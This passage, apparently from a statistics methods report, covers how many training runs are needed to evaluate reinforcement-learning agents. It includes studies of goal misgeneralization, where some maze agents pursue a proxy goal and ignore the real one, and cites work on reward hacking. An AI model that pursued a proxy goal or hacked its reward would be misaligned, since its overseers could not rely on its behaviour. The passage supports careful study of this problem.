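To check the coverage of these intervals, meaning how often they contain the true value, Agarwal and colleagues trained another 100 DER agents per game and treated the result from all 200 runs as the true value. They drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs and counted how often the interval contained that value. Coverage was good from about 10 runs per game, but with 3 runs the intervals were too narrow. Bootstrap intervals for single games needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games their coverage was still below 95% with 30.

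A rough calculation explains most of this. Resampling *N* scores gives a variance that is, on average, (*N* − 1)/*N* of the true variance, because the bootstrap measures distances from the sample mean instead of the unknown true mean. With 3 runs, this makes the interval about 18% too narrow. Pooling many games doesn't correct this error, but it does make the estimate of the spread more stable. Estimates from three scores in a single game are very erratic, but over 26 games the overestimates and underestimates largely cancel. The table shows the approximate coverage of a 95% bootstrap interval for a mean if the scores follow a bell curve.

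| Runs per task | One task | Many tasks pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 89% |
| 5 | 85% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 20 | 93% | 94% |
| 30 | 94% | 95% |

Real scores are often skewed or fall into groups, which lowers the coverage further.

### Summaries of many scores

Agarwal and colleagues also wanted a better summary than the mean or the median. A single game can dominate the mean. For instance, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond. The median could stay the same even if an algorithm scored zero on nearly half the games.

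They mainly recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average of all the pooled scores after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. The IQM needs far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement, and it has much less bias. When the number of runs increased from 3 to 100, SPR's expected IQM changed by 0.006 and its expected median by 0.05.

A performance profile shows all the scores instead of condensing them into one number. For each threshold τ, it plots the share of runs that score above τ:

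$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

Here $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run *n* on task *m*, and 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The curve starts near 1 and falls as the threshold rises. One extreme run can move the curve by at most 1/(*MN*) at any point.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of algorithm X beats a run of algorithm Y on a randomly chosen task. It is calculated by pairing every run of X with every run of Y on each task, finding the fraction of pairs that X wins, with a tie counted as half a win, and averaging these fractions over tasks. It ignores the size of the improvement, so an algorithm that is always 1% better gets the same value as one that is always twice as good. On Procgen, Agarwal and colleagues found that several algorithms had only a 50 to 70% chance of beating the ones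 they had supposedly improved on, and one had a 40 to 50% chance.

The optimality gap measures how far the scores fall short of a target γ, usually 1:

$$\gamma - \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min(x_{m,n},\gamma)$$

Scores above the target count as equal to it, so an excellent result on one game can't make up for a poor result on another.

These summaries can rank the same algorithms differently, as they did on the full Atari benchmark. If researchers choose one summary after seeing the results and report only that one, they may make an algorithm look better than it is. Agarwal and colleagues suggest reporting several summaries, with intervals, and advise against sorting results into "significant" and "not significant".

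### Objections to dropping the tails

In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson and colleagues criticize the use of the IQM, asking whether researchers choose it because they care about the middle half of the runs or because it lets them use fewer runs. DQN, a widely used algorithm, failed catastrophically in a few runs in nearly every environment they tested. In a simulated moon landing, some agents flew away and never came back, and in a task with a cliff, some learned to jump off it in every episode. An IQM over the runs in one environment may leave out all these agents, even though a user of the algorithm would want to know about them.

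Agarwal and colleagues, who proposed the IQM, told Patterson and colleagues that it was meant for collections of environments, where it prevents a few trivial or practically impossible games from dominating the result. This largely settles the disagreement, since both groups accept the IQM for a benchmark of many games and the objection concerns its use in a single environment. Agarwal and colleagues also propose a summary that keeps the bad runs, the mean of the lowest quarter of the scores.

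Patterson and colleagues are also more skeptical about small samples. In PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, about 5% of DQN runs did very badly. A researcher who trains ten agents has a 60% chance of seeing none of these runs (0.95¹⁰), and will then overestimate the average and underestimate the spread. In their example of ten runs with no bad ones, four of the intervals missed the true mean. The Bernstein interval included it, but was so wide that they needed as many as 1,000 runs to distinguish DQN from another algorithm, compared with 30 for the bootstrap. About 20 runs were enough for an accurate bootstrap interval in this case. They consider 5 runs too few for strong claims in almost any study, and warn that even 30 can be too few if the scores are heavily skewed.

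This is consistent with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that 10 runs are enough, because that finding applies to summaries of 26 games, in which a rare failure on one game has little effect.

### Intervals for individual agents

Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals for describing individual agents. The researcher chooses the share β of future agents that the interval should contain and the confidence that it contains at least that share. The calculation starts from the percentiles of the observed scores and widens the range to allow for the small sample.

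The widest such interval, without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, runs from the lowest observed score to the highest. With *n* agents, the confidence that this range contains at least a share β of all future agents is

$$1 - n\beta^{\,n-1} + (n-1)\beta^{\,n}$$

Under this formula, a researcher needs 46 agents to be 95% confident that the range contains 90% of future agents, and 14 to be 95% confident that it contains 70%. With ten agents, the researcher can be 95% confident only that the range contains about 60%. Tolerance intervals are therefore most useful in larger studies.

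Some papers shade the area between the lowest and highest run, but this band tends to widen as runs are added. If scores follow a bell curve, the range is on average 2.3 standard deviations wide with 5 runs and 4.1 with 30. Patterson and colleagues repeated a well-known HalfCheetah experiment with 30 runs instead of the original 5. They matched the published average after adding an exploration phase that the original paper hadn't mentioned, but their bands were wider. They came closer to the published bands by keeping only the best 5 of the 30 seeds. This does not show that the original researchers selected their seeds, because using fewer runs would have narrowed the band anyway.

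### From Atari scores to tests of goals

A test of an agent's goal often has just one task, such as the choice between a red line and a yellow gem. There is then nothing to stratify, so the "one task" column of the table above applies. With ten agents, a bootstrap interval has coverage of about 90% at best.

Testing the agents on more pairs of objects doesn't give the same benefit as adding Atari games. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate agent for every game, so a lucky run on one game had no effect on the others. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested the same 512 agents on all 11 pairs of objects. If we resampled each pair separately, we would treat one agent's 11 scores as if they came from 11 agents. In another batch of their agents, the scores on two tests had an R² of 0.56, which implies a correlation of about 0.75. Resampling those tests separately would make the interval for their average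 too narrow by a factor of about 1.3 (√1.75). Resampling whole agents, with each agent's scores kept together, avoids this problem.

The choice of summary score matters even more, because the most important result may be a small group of agents with a different goal. The table compares three hypothetical training procedures with 20 agents each. In the first, 16 agents have a preference score of 0.95 for the gem and 4 have 0.05.

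| Summary | 16 agents at 0.95, 4 at 0.05 | 20 agents at 0.77 | 20 agents at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 + 0.18 = 0.95 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| IQM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Mean of the lowest quarter | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Standard deviation | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of agents above 0.9 | 80% | 0% | 100% |

The IQM drops five agents at each end, including all four that avoid the gem, so it can't distinguish the first procedure from the third. The mean can't distinguish the first from the second, and no agent from the first procedure behaves like one that scores 0.77. A bootstrap interval for the IQM would run from about 0.68 to 0.95, which might lead readers to suspect a problem but wouldn't show them that there are two groups.

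The performance profile works well even for a single task. For the first procedure, it stays at 80% for every threshold between 0.05 and 0.95, and a long flat stretch like this indicates two separate groups. The optimality gap adds nothing to the mean, because preference scores never exceed 1 and the gap to a target of 1 is therefore one minus the mean. The probability of improvement is useful for comparing two training procedures. It is the chance that an agent from one prefers the gem more strongly than an agent from the other. If the same agents face two test conditions, it makes more sense to report the share of agents whose preference fell from one condition to the other.

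For the mean of a single task with fewer than about 20 agents, a t interval is usually safer than the bootstrap. For the five imaginary agents from earlier, with scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10, the t interval runs from 0.21 to 1.14 and the bootstrap interval from about 0.35 to 0.93. The bootstrap interval stays below 1, but it is only 63% as wide, and much of that apparent precision is false. A bootstrap interval for a mean also can't extend beyond the observed scores. If all five agents had scored exactly 0.95, both intervals would have had zero width. In such cases it is better to count the agents that prefer each object and calculate an exact interval for the count.

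### Eight seeds and a band of one standard error

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments on goal misgeneralization are a good example of current practice. They tested their theory with a mouse in three kinds of maze. In the first, Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner during training, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal. In the second, a dish usually marks the position of the cheese. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and the proxy goal is to collect more keys than it can use.

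One study varied the share α of training levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal, from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. It compared ordinary training on randomly drawn levels with methods that seek out levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible return. It then tested each trained agent on 256 distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training produced agents that ignored the cheese unless α was around 10%, while all the other methods still worked at 1%.

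They trained eight seeds per setting in Cheese in the Corner and seem to have trained a similar number in the other two mazes. With five training methods and seven values of α, eight seeds throughout would have taken about 1,140 GPU-hours, and their main experiments took 1,200.

Their graphs show the mean over seeds with a shaded band of one standard error on either side. With eight seeds, this band has a confidence level of only about 65%, though many readers probably take it for a 95% interval. A 95% t interval would extend 2.36 standard errors on either side. Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting standard errors because researchers should choose a confidence level deliberately instead of getting a low one by default.

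Comparing two bands by eye is also risky. If two equally wide one-standard-error bands just touch, the means are 2 standard errors apart. The standard error of their difference is √2 times as large as each one, which gives t = 1.41 and p = 0.18, so two bands can be clearly separate without a significant difference. If two 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.005, so overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. Agarwal and colleagues and Patterson and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the difference itself. In the maze experiments, these details matter for the smaller gaps between similar methods, but not for the largest gaps, which are between agents that nearly always find the cheese and agents that mostly ignore it.

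Readers can recover the standard deviation by multiplying the half-width of the band by √8, or about 2.8. The standard deviation helps them interpret a mean in the middle of the scale. If four of eight agents always reach the cheese and four never do, the mean is 0.5 and the band extends 0.19 on either side. If all eight reach it half the time, the mean is the same but the band is very narrow.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also checked that the agents were capable. Agents that did badly on the distinguishing levels still did well on ordinary ones and scored highly when judged by the proxy goal. This is strong evidence that the agents, on the whole, pursued the proxy rather than failing from lack of skill. But each graph averages over the seeds separately, so readers can't match an agent's score on one measure with its score on another. The paper also maps where the cheese has to be for an agent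 to find it. Each map shows the agent from the first of the eight seeds, and some include places where that agent misses the cheese but an agent from another seed might not.

### Showing every agent

With so few agents, the simplest solution is to plot all of them. Patterson and colleagues recommend showing individual runs. In a goal test, the most useful plot has one dot per agent, with capability on one axis and preference on the other, which makes it easy to tell indifferent agents from incapable ones. If there are two test conditions, a line can join each agent's two dots.

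The time limit on episodes affects measured capability. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock its way out of a valley, Patterson and colleagues tested one algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. With the shortest limit, average performance looked better and the runs looked much more alike, because the limit hid how badly some agents were stuck. Reporting the share of episodes that reach the limit reveals such agents.

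A good capability score can also come from strange behavior. Henderson and colleagues describe a simulated swimmer that can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, without learning to swim properly. They recommend showing videos of the trained agents as well as their scores.

Along with the plot, a report on a few agents should give the number of agents, the number of episodes per agent, the mean with a 95% interval, and the standard deviation between agents. It should also include every agent's scores, so that readers can calculate other summaries. Publishing only the seeds is not enough, because retraining from them may give different scores. When Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice from the same 100 seeds, the scores from the two sets of runs were only weakly correlated.

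## How many runs are needed to find or rule out a minority goal?

If agents fall into groups that pursue different goals, their mean preference score may not describe any of them. The share of training seeds that produce each kind of agent is more useful. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied such groups by training small language models to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. The training questions fitted two rules equally well, the correct rule of English grammar and a cruder one based on word order. On test sentences that distinguish the rules, a model that always follows the grammatical rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the cruder rule scores 0%.

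Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%. Either pattern could produce a mean of 70%. Training text that favored the grammatical rule made more seeds learn it, but some seeds learned the other rule even with the most favorable text.

### Existence and frequency

An existence claim is a claim that a training procedure can produce an agent with a certain goal. One such agent can establish it, provided that researchers test the agent in enough episodes and check that it is still capable. If they found the agent by searching through many others, they should test it again on new levels, because a search also selects agents that scored well by chance. A frequency claim is about how often the procedure produces such agents, and supporting one takes many runs.

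Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026), in *Below the Noise Floor*, trained a small language model to choose the right software function for a healthcare request, with a larger model as its teacher. With one training method, two seeds averaged about 85% accuracy and the third scored 0.9%. For 107 of the 111 test requests, the third model wrote some reasoning and stopped before naming a function. This run shows that the method can fail badly, although the model failed through lack of capability rather than because it had a different goal. But one failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

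The claim that a procedure never produces a certain kind of agent is a claim that the frequency of such agents is zero. Sahu and Pandey (2026) made a claim of this kind in an early draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* and later corrected it. They retrained a model that operates websites from screenshots, to fix errors such as not clicking the "Remote" filter on a copy of a job site. The retrained model clicked the filter in 0 of 14 cases, and they concluded that training could not fix this error. When they repeated the training with five seeds, the models clicked it in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of new cases.

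### The exact interval and the rule of three

Suppose *x* of *n* agents pursue the minority goal. The standard exact interval for the true share is the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose 95% limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

$$\Pr(X\ge x;\,p_L)=0.025,\qquad \Pr(X\le x;\,p_U)=0.025$$

Here *X* is the count in a new sample of *n* agents. If the true share is *p*, *X* equals *j* with probability $\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$. So if the true share were $p_L$, the probability of a count of *x* or more would be 2.5%. If it were $p_U$, the probability of a count of *x* or fewer would be 2.5%. Most statistical software can calculate these limits. For 2 agents out of 10, they are 2.5% and 56%.

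When no agent shows the behavior, the lower limit is zero and the second equation reduces to $(1-p_U)^n = 0.025$, so

$$p_U = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

A researcher who trains 10 agents and sees no sign of a proxy goal can't rule out that as many as 31% of all seeds produce it.

Thulin (2013) explains in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that the exact interval contains the true share at least 95% of the time, whatever that share is. It is wider than Wilson's interval, by about 1/*n* in large samples. For 0 out of 10, Wilson's upper limit is 28%, while an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed share would have zero width. The exact interval is worth its extra width if the purpose is to rule out a dangerous minority.

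When only the upper limit matters, the researcher can put the whole 5% error on that side, which gives a limit of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect.

| Runs, none with the behavior | Two-sided 95% upper limit | One-sided 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
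|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 31% | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 12% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 3.0% | 3% |
| 500 | 0.74% | 0.60% | 0.6% |
| 1,500 | 0.25% | 0.20% | 0.2% |

The one-sided formula also helps with planning. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, consider a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If 7 patients receive an additional protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. In general, the number of runs that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one agent of a kind with frequency *p* is

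$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A 95% chance of seeing a minority goal at least once requires 29 runs if the goal occurs in 1 in 10 seeds, and about 1,500 if it occurs in 1 in 500. With 500 runs, the chance of seeing the rarer goal is only 63%. The 1 in 500 rate is a very rough estimate, because only one of the 512 maze agents had a unique strong preference, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 92.

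### What a zero leaves open

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to tests for goals. If a test detects a goal in only half of the agents that have it, the upper limit on that goal's frequency doubles. A test with the wrong pair of objects may detect it in none of them. For example, differences between maze agents appeared in tests with a green line but not in tests with the red line.

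The runs also have to vary in everything the claim covers. Sahu and Pandey trained 24 models on different parts of one batch of data, and all of them clicked the filter in at least 10% of cases. With none below 10%, the exact upper limit on the rate of such failures is 14%. But when they drew new batches of data, 3 of 10 models fell below 10%. The 14% limit applied only to models trained on the first batch.

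### Are there groups at all?

A histogram or dot plot of the agents' scores is the best place to start. If the smaller group makes up 10% of seeds, 29 runs will probably include at least one member, but a single low score could also be an outlier. With 61 runs, there is a 95% chance of including at least three members, which begin to look like a group.

Hartigan's dip test checks whether the scores could come from a distribution with a single peak by measuring the largest gap between the observed distribution and the best-fitting single-peaked one. For the "Remote" filter, Sahu and Pandey got a p-value of 0.38 with 5 runs and 0.07 with 10. They write that the second result rejects a single peak, though it is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Zhao and colleagues got a p-value below 0.001 with 80 seeds in an experiment on multiple-choice questions. These two studies suggest that ten runs may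 give weak evidence of two groups and that a convincing test may need several dozen, depending on how far apart the groups are and how equal in size.

A mixture model estimates the groups directly. Suppose each agent plays *E* episodes and agent *s* chooses the gem in $x_s$ of them. With two groups, the probability of this count is

$$P(x_s) = \pi\,\mathrm{Bin}(x_s; E, p_1) + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{Bin}(x_s; E, p_2)$$

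Here π is the share of seeds in the first group, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances that an agent from each group chooses the gem, and Bin is the binomial probability. A fitting program finds the three values that make the observed counts most likely. It can also calculate the probability that a given agent belongs to the first group. For agents that fall between the two groups, this probability shows uncertainty that a label would hide.

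This version assumes that all agents in a group have exactly the same preference. With 1,000 episodes per agent, even differences of a few percentage points contradict that assumption, and the program may fit extra groups to account for them. It is usually better to let preferences vary within each group, for example by replacing the binomial with a beta-binomial distribution.

To choose between one group and two, researchers often compare the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is

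$$\mathrm{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln L$$

where *k* is the number of fitted values, *n* the number of agents and *L* the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. A lower BIC is better, so a second group has to improve the fit by enough to justify its additional values. Sahu and Pandey found that two groups beat one by 13 points, which most statisticians would call strong evidence. The estimated groups clicked the filter in about 9% and 80% of cases, with 40% of runs in the lower group.

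That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a mixture of two bell curves can also fit a single skewed group better than one bell curve does, and scores that pile up near 0 or 100% are often skewed. The estimated share is also uncertain. Even if we knew which group each run belonged to, four runs out of 10 would give an exact confidence interval from 12% to 74%. Sahu and Pandey rightly reject the mean as a summary of these runs, but the interquartile mean they report instead, 0.56, also falls in the gap between the groups.

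Two groups can also be an artifact of the measure. Zhao and colleagues trained models to add long numbers, and at first counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. Under that measure, a model that often gets one digit wrong scores near zero, like a model that can't add at all. The groups remained when they repeated the analysis with a continuous measure of error.

### Fixing the cut-off beforehand

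To count the agents that pursue the minority goal, the researcher needs a rule for identifying them, and the count may depend heavily on that rule. Sumit and colleagues count a run as collapsed if its accuracy is below 55%. With one of their methods, five seeds scored 31.5%, 48.7%, 62.2%, 81.1% and 82.0%, so two of the five collapsed. A cut-off of 45% would have given one collapse, and 65% would have given three. They describe these runs as two distinct groups, but the five scores could just as well come from one wide distribution.

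A researcher who chooses the cut-off after seeing the scores can unintentionally pick the one that makes two procedures look most different, which makes the p-value too small. A separate measurement can supply the cut-off instead, as when Ramanauskas and Şimşek used an invisible object to set 80% as a full preference. Pilot agents can also supply it if the researcher leaves them out of the final count. Reporting the count for two or three reasonable cut-offs shows how much the choice matters.

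Another option is to run a significance test on each agent and count the significant results. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, show how to allow for false positives in such a count. If a share γ of agents would give a true positive and each of the others has a probability α of a false one, the expected share of positives is

$$\theta = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\alpha$$

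In one simulation by Ince, Kay and Schyns, 32 of 50 participants showed a significant effect at α = 0.05. From this, the estimated share of the population with the effect, γ, is 62%, with a 96% interval from 47% to 76%. A test of the mean found no significant effect, because the individual effects ran in opposite directions and canceled. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* (Ince, Kay and Schyns, 2022) notes that the method also works for neural networks, though not for a single network.

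To detect a goal that few agents have, α has to be much smaller than the fraction of agents with that goal. At α = 0.05, about 26 of 512 indifferent agents would test positive by chance. Significance alone is also a poor definition of a goal, since a preference of 54% can be significant over 1,000 episodes. Using a strict cut-off, such as a preference of 80%, and testing each agent over many episodes avoids both problems.

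### Comparing two training procedures

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a change in training reduces the share of seeds that pursue a proxy goal. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for the number of runs per procedure:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

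The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%. If the change reduces the share from 90% to 60%, the formula gives 29 agents per procedure. For a reduction from 60% to 50%, it gives 385, mainly because the difference is a third as large and the formula divides by its square.

The formula uses the normal curve, which only approximates the distribution of counts. The version in *Statistical primer* pools the two shares when calculating the variance under the null hypothesis, and gives a slightly larger number of runs. A continuity correction, such as the one in *Hypothesis testing and sample size considerations for the test-negative design*, accounts for counts changing in whole steps. The corrected number of runs is close to the number needed for Fisher's exact test, the most common exact test for two shares.

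| True shares | Simple formula | Pooled variance | With continuity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 29 | 32 | 38 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 388 | 408 |
| 10% and 2% | 135 | 138 | 162 |

The last row is typical of a minority goal. Reliably detecting even a fivefold reduction takes well over 100 agents per procedure.

Fisher's test holds the total number of proxy-seeking agents fixed and calculates how often chance would divide them between the procedures at least as unevenly as observed. With three agents per procedure, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.05, because even 3 against 0 gives 0.10. With five, the counts must differ by at least four. If the true shares are 90% and 60%, a difference that large occurs only about 5% of the time. Sumit and colleagues' data have the same limitation. Two of five runs with a teacher collapsed and none of six without one did, which gives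 p = 0.18.

Fisher's test is also stricter than its nominal 5% level. With ten agents per procedure and a true share of 50% in both, it produces a false positive in only 1.3% of experiments. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* attributes this mainly to the small number of possible results. Unconditional exact tests have more possible results because they don't treat the total as fixed. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) compares the two approaches over a grid of 99 × 99 pairs of true shares and finds that the unconditional tests have more power.

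One of them, Boschloo's test, ranks the possible results by their Fisher p-value. It then calculates how often a result at least as extreme would occur if both procedures had the same share of agents pursuing the proxy, using the share that makes this most likely. Suppose all 10 agents from one procedure pursue the proxy and 6 of 10 from the other do. Fisher's test gives p = 0.087 and Boschloo's gives p = 0.042. If the true shares are 90% and 60%, an experiment with ten agents per procedure has 15% power with Fisher's test and 29% with Boschloo's, so even with Boschloo's test it would miss the difference more than two times out of three. Researchers should choose the test before they see the counts, since picking whichever gives the smaller p-value would raise the rate of false positives.

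## How many training runs does a condition difference need?

When researchers compare mean preference scores instead of counting agents of each kind, the number of seeds they need depends mainly on how much the scores vary across agents and on the smallest difference they want to detect.

Suppose each of *n* agents provides one difference between two test conditions. These differences have a true mean of δ and a variance of *V*, which includes both the real variation between agents and the luck in their episodes. The standard error of the mean difference is then √(*V*/*n*). A test at the 5% level declares a difference when the estimate lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The estimates scatter around δ in a bell curve, and 80% of such a curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. For 80% power, δ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving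 δ = 2.80 √(*V*/*n*) for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,V}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}$$

where α is the significance level, 1 − β is the power, and the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. With two separately trained groups, the variances of the scores add up, and the number of agents per group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,(\omega_A^2+\omega_B^2)}{\delta^2}$$

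The five imaginary agents from earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.37, were too few to distinguish their mean preference from the 0.50 of an indifferent agent. If the true mean is 0.70, 0.20 above indifference, the first formula gives 7.85 × (0.37/0.20)² = 26.9, or 27 seeds. Detecting a drop of 0.20 between two test conditions also takes 27 seeds if the agents' drops have a standard deviation of 0.37. Detecting a difference of 0.20 between two separate groups, each with that standard deviation, takes 54 agents per group.

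These figures are slightly too low, because 1.96 and 0.84 are correct only if the spread is known. When researchers estimate it from the same agents, they need the larger multipliers of the t distribution, which raise the requirement from 27 to 29. A rule of thumb is to add two seeds to a paired comparison and one to each of two separate groups. The correction matters most when the formula gives a small number. For example, Reveron-Fonseca calculates that three pairs of agents can detect a 20-point gap between his two networks. With three pairs, a t test needs an estimate at least 4.3 standard errors from zero to reach significance, so its power would be only about 38%, but five pairs would be enough.

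Halving the difference δ quadruples the number of seeds needed, which is easy to underestimate. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* simplifies the paired formula to 8/(δ/*s*)², where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. The guide says nearly 80 seeds can reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, but its own formula gives 200, and 80 seeds would give little more than 40% power.

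### What can go wrong with five seeds

Colas and colleagues got the misleading p-value of 0.031 mentioned at the beginning by comparing OpenAI's implementation of DDPG with itself on HalfCheetah. A bootstrap interval for the difference in return, 259 to 1,564, also excluded zero.

To find out how often this happens, they repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap found a false difference about 10% of the time. Welch's t test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, did so slightly more than 5% of the time, perhaps because the scores seemed to fall into two clusters. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs and suggest a significance level below 0.05 even for Welch's test.

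Their next example compares two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to the agent's actions and another that adds it to the network's weights. In a pilot with five seeds each, the mean returns were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's test gave p = 0.10, while the bootstrap confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Colas and colleagues calculated that if the true difference was 1,382, as in the pilot, five seeds per version had a 51% chance of missing it and ten had a 19% chance. They then ran ten seeds per version, and both tests found the difference.

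The 51% and 19% are for a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would miss the difference about 64% of the time with five seeds and 31% with ten. It would need about 13 seeds per version to reach 80% power.

The calculation also assumes that the pilot measured the true difference correctly, but the pilot's difference of 1,382 had a standard error of 745. If the true difference were 800, the experiment would need about 35 seeds per version. It is safer to base the calculation on the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and to choose that difference before seeing the results, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends.

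Researchers need a pilot to estimate the spread across seeds, and small pilots tend to underestimate it. With five seeds, the estimated standard deviation is on average 6% too low, and individual estimates are often much further off. Colas and colleagues consider a true difference of 0.9 standard deviations, for which the power calculation gives 17 seeds per group if the spread is correct. If the pilot underestimates both groups' standard deviations by 40%, the calculation gives 7 seeds per group, and the real power is slightly under 50%.

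An error this large in both groups is uncommon. For bell-shaped scores, a five-seed pilot underestimates one standard deviation by at least 40% in about 16% of cases, so both errors occur in fewer than 3%. A paired comparison requires estimating only one standard deviation, so its risk is 16%. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 seeds in the pilot and more seeds in the main experiment than the formula prescribes. Few researchers can discard 20 trained agents, but they can usually include the pilot agents in the final analysis if they used them only to estimate the spread and did not look at the difference between conditions.

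### Which test holds up?

Preference scores often lack the bell shape that a t test assumes. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) compares six tests on simulated scores with bell-shaped, skewed and two-peaked distributions, and on real scores from 192 runs each of the algorithms SAC and TD3 on HalfCheetah.

Welch's test was the most robust. Its false positive rate rose to about 10% in some comparisons with skewed scores, even in large samples, and was somewhat too high for two-peaked scores with fewer than ten seeds. Colas and colleagues recommend using it with a lower significance level, such as 0.01, when the distribution of scores is uncertain. They now advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 50 seeds.

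The Mann–Whitney test replaces scores with their ranks and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. When Colas and colleagues used it to compare a skewed distribution with a symmetric one, it had a very high false positive rate, which increased with the number of seeds. It also did badly when two-peaked distributions had different spreads. Many textbooks nonetheless recommend rank tests for scores that aren't bell-shaped.

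Whether to call these results false depends on the question. In the section on summary scores, one hypothetical procedure produces 16 agents that score 0.95 and 4 that score 0.05, and another produces 20 agents that all score 0.77. The means are equal, so Welch's test detects no difference. The Mann–Whitney test gives a p-value below 0.001, because a random agent from the first procedure outscores one from the second 80% of the time. The procedures differ, but a researcher who reported a difference in mean preference would be wrong.

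Colas and colleagues also warn against permutation tests with fewer than ten seeds per group. A permutation test shuffles the group labels and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the observed one. In their simulations with two seeds per group, the test gave a significant result about 30% of the time when the true difference was half a standard deviation. An exact permutation test can't do this, because there are only six ways to assign four scores to two groups of two, which makes its smallest two-sided p-value 2/6, or 0.33. The error probably came from their implementation failing to count the observed split, rather than from the method itself.

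### Flipping the signs

For paired data, the corresponding exact test is the sign-flip test. If changing the condition has no effect on any agent, each agent's difference is due to chance and could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The researcher calculates the mean difference under every combination of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

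Ronald Fisher proposed this test in 1935. According to *Multiple testing* (2026), he applied it to Charles Darwin's measurements of maize plants, in which each cross-fertilized plant was paired with a self-fertilized one. The differences within the 15 pairs have 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of signs.

With very few pairs the test can't produce a small p-value. Reversing all the signs of a combination gives an equally extreme mean, so at least two of the 2ⁿ combinations always count, and *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) gives the resulting minimum as

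$$p \ge \frac{2}{2^{n}}$$

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, for example, three pairs of training runs differed by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. All three differences favor the same method, but the p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, the same as for the simpler sign test mentioned earlier. Six pairs can reach 0.031, but only if all six differences have the same sign. If agents' differences follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.37, about 71% of agents have a positive difference, and the chance that all six do is about 12%. With seven pairs, the p-value can be below 0.05 even if one of the two smallest differences has the opposite sign.

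Under the rule in *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025), researchers may claim a small improvement only if the sign-flip p-value is below 0.05 and a bootstrap interval lies entirely above zero. An experiment with five or fewer pairs cannot satisfy this rule, which seems reasonable because the bootstrap performs badly at that size.

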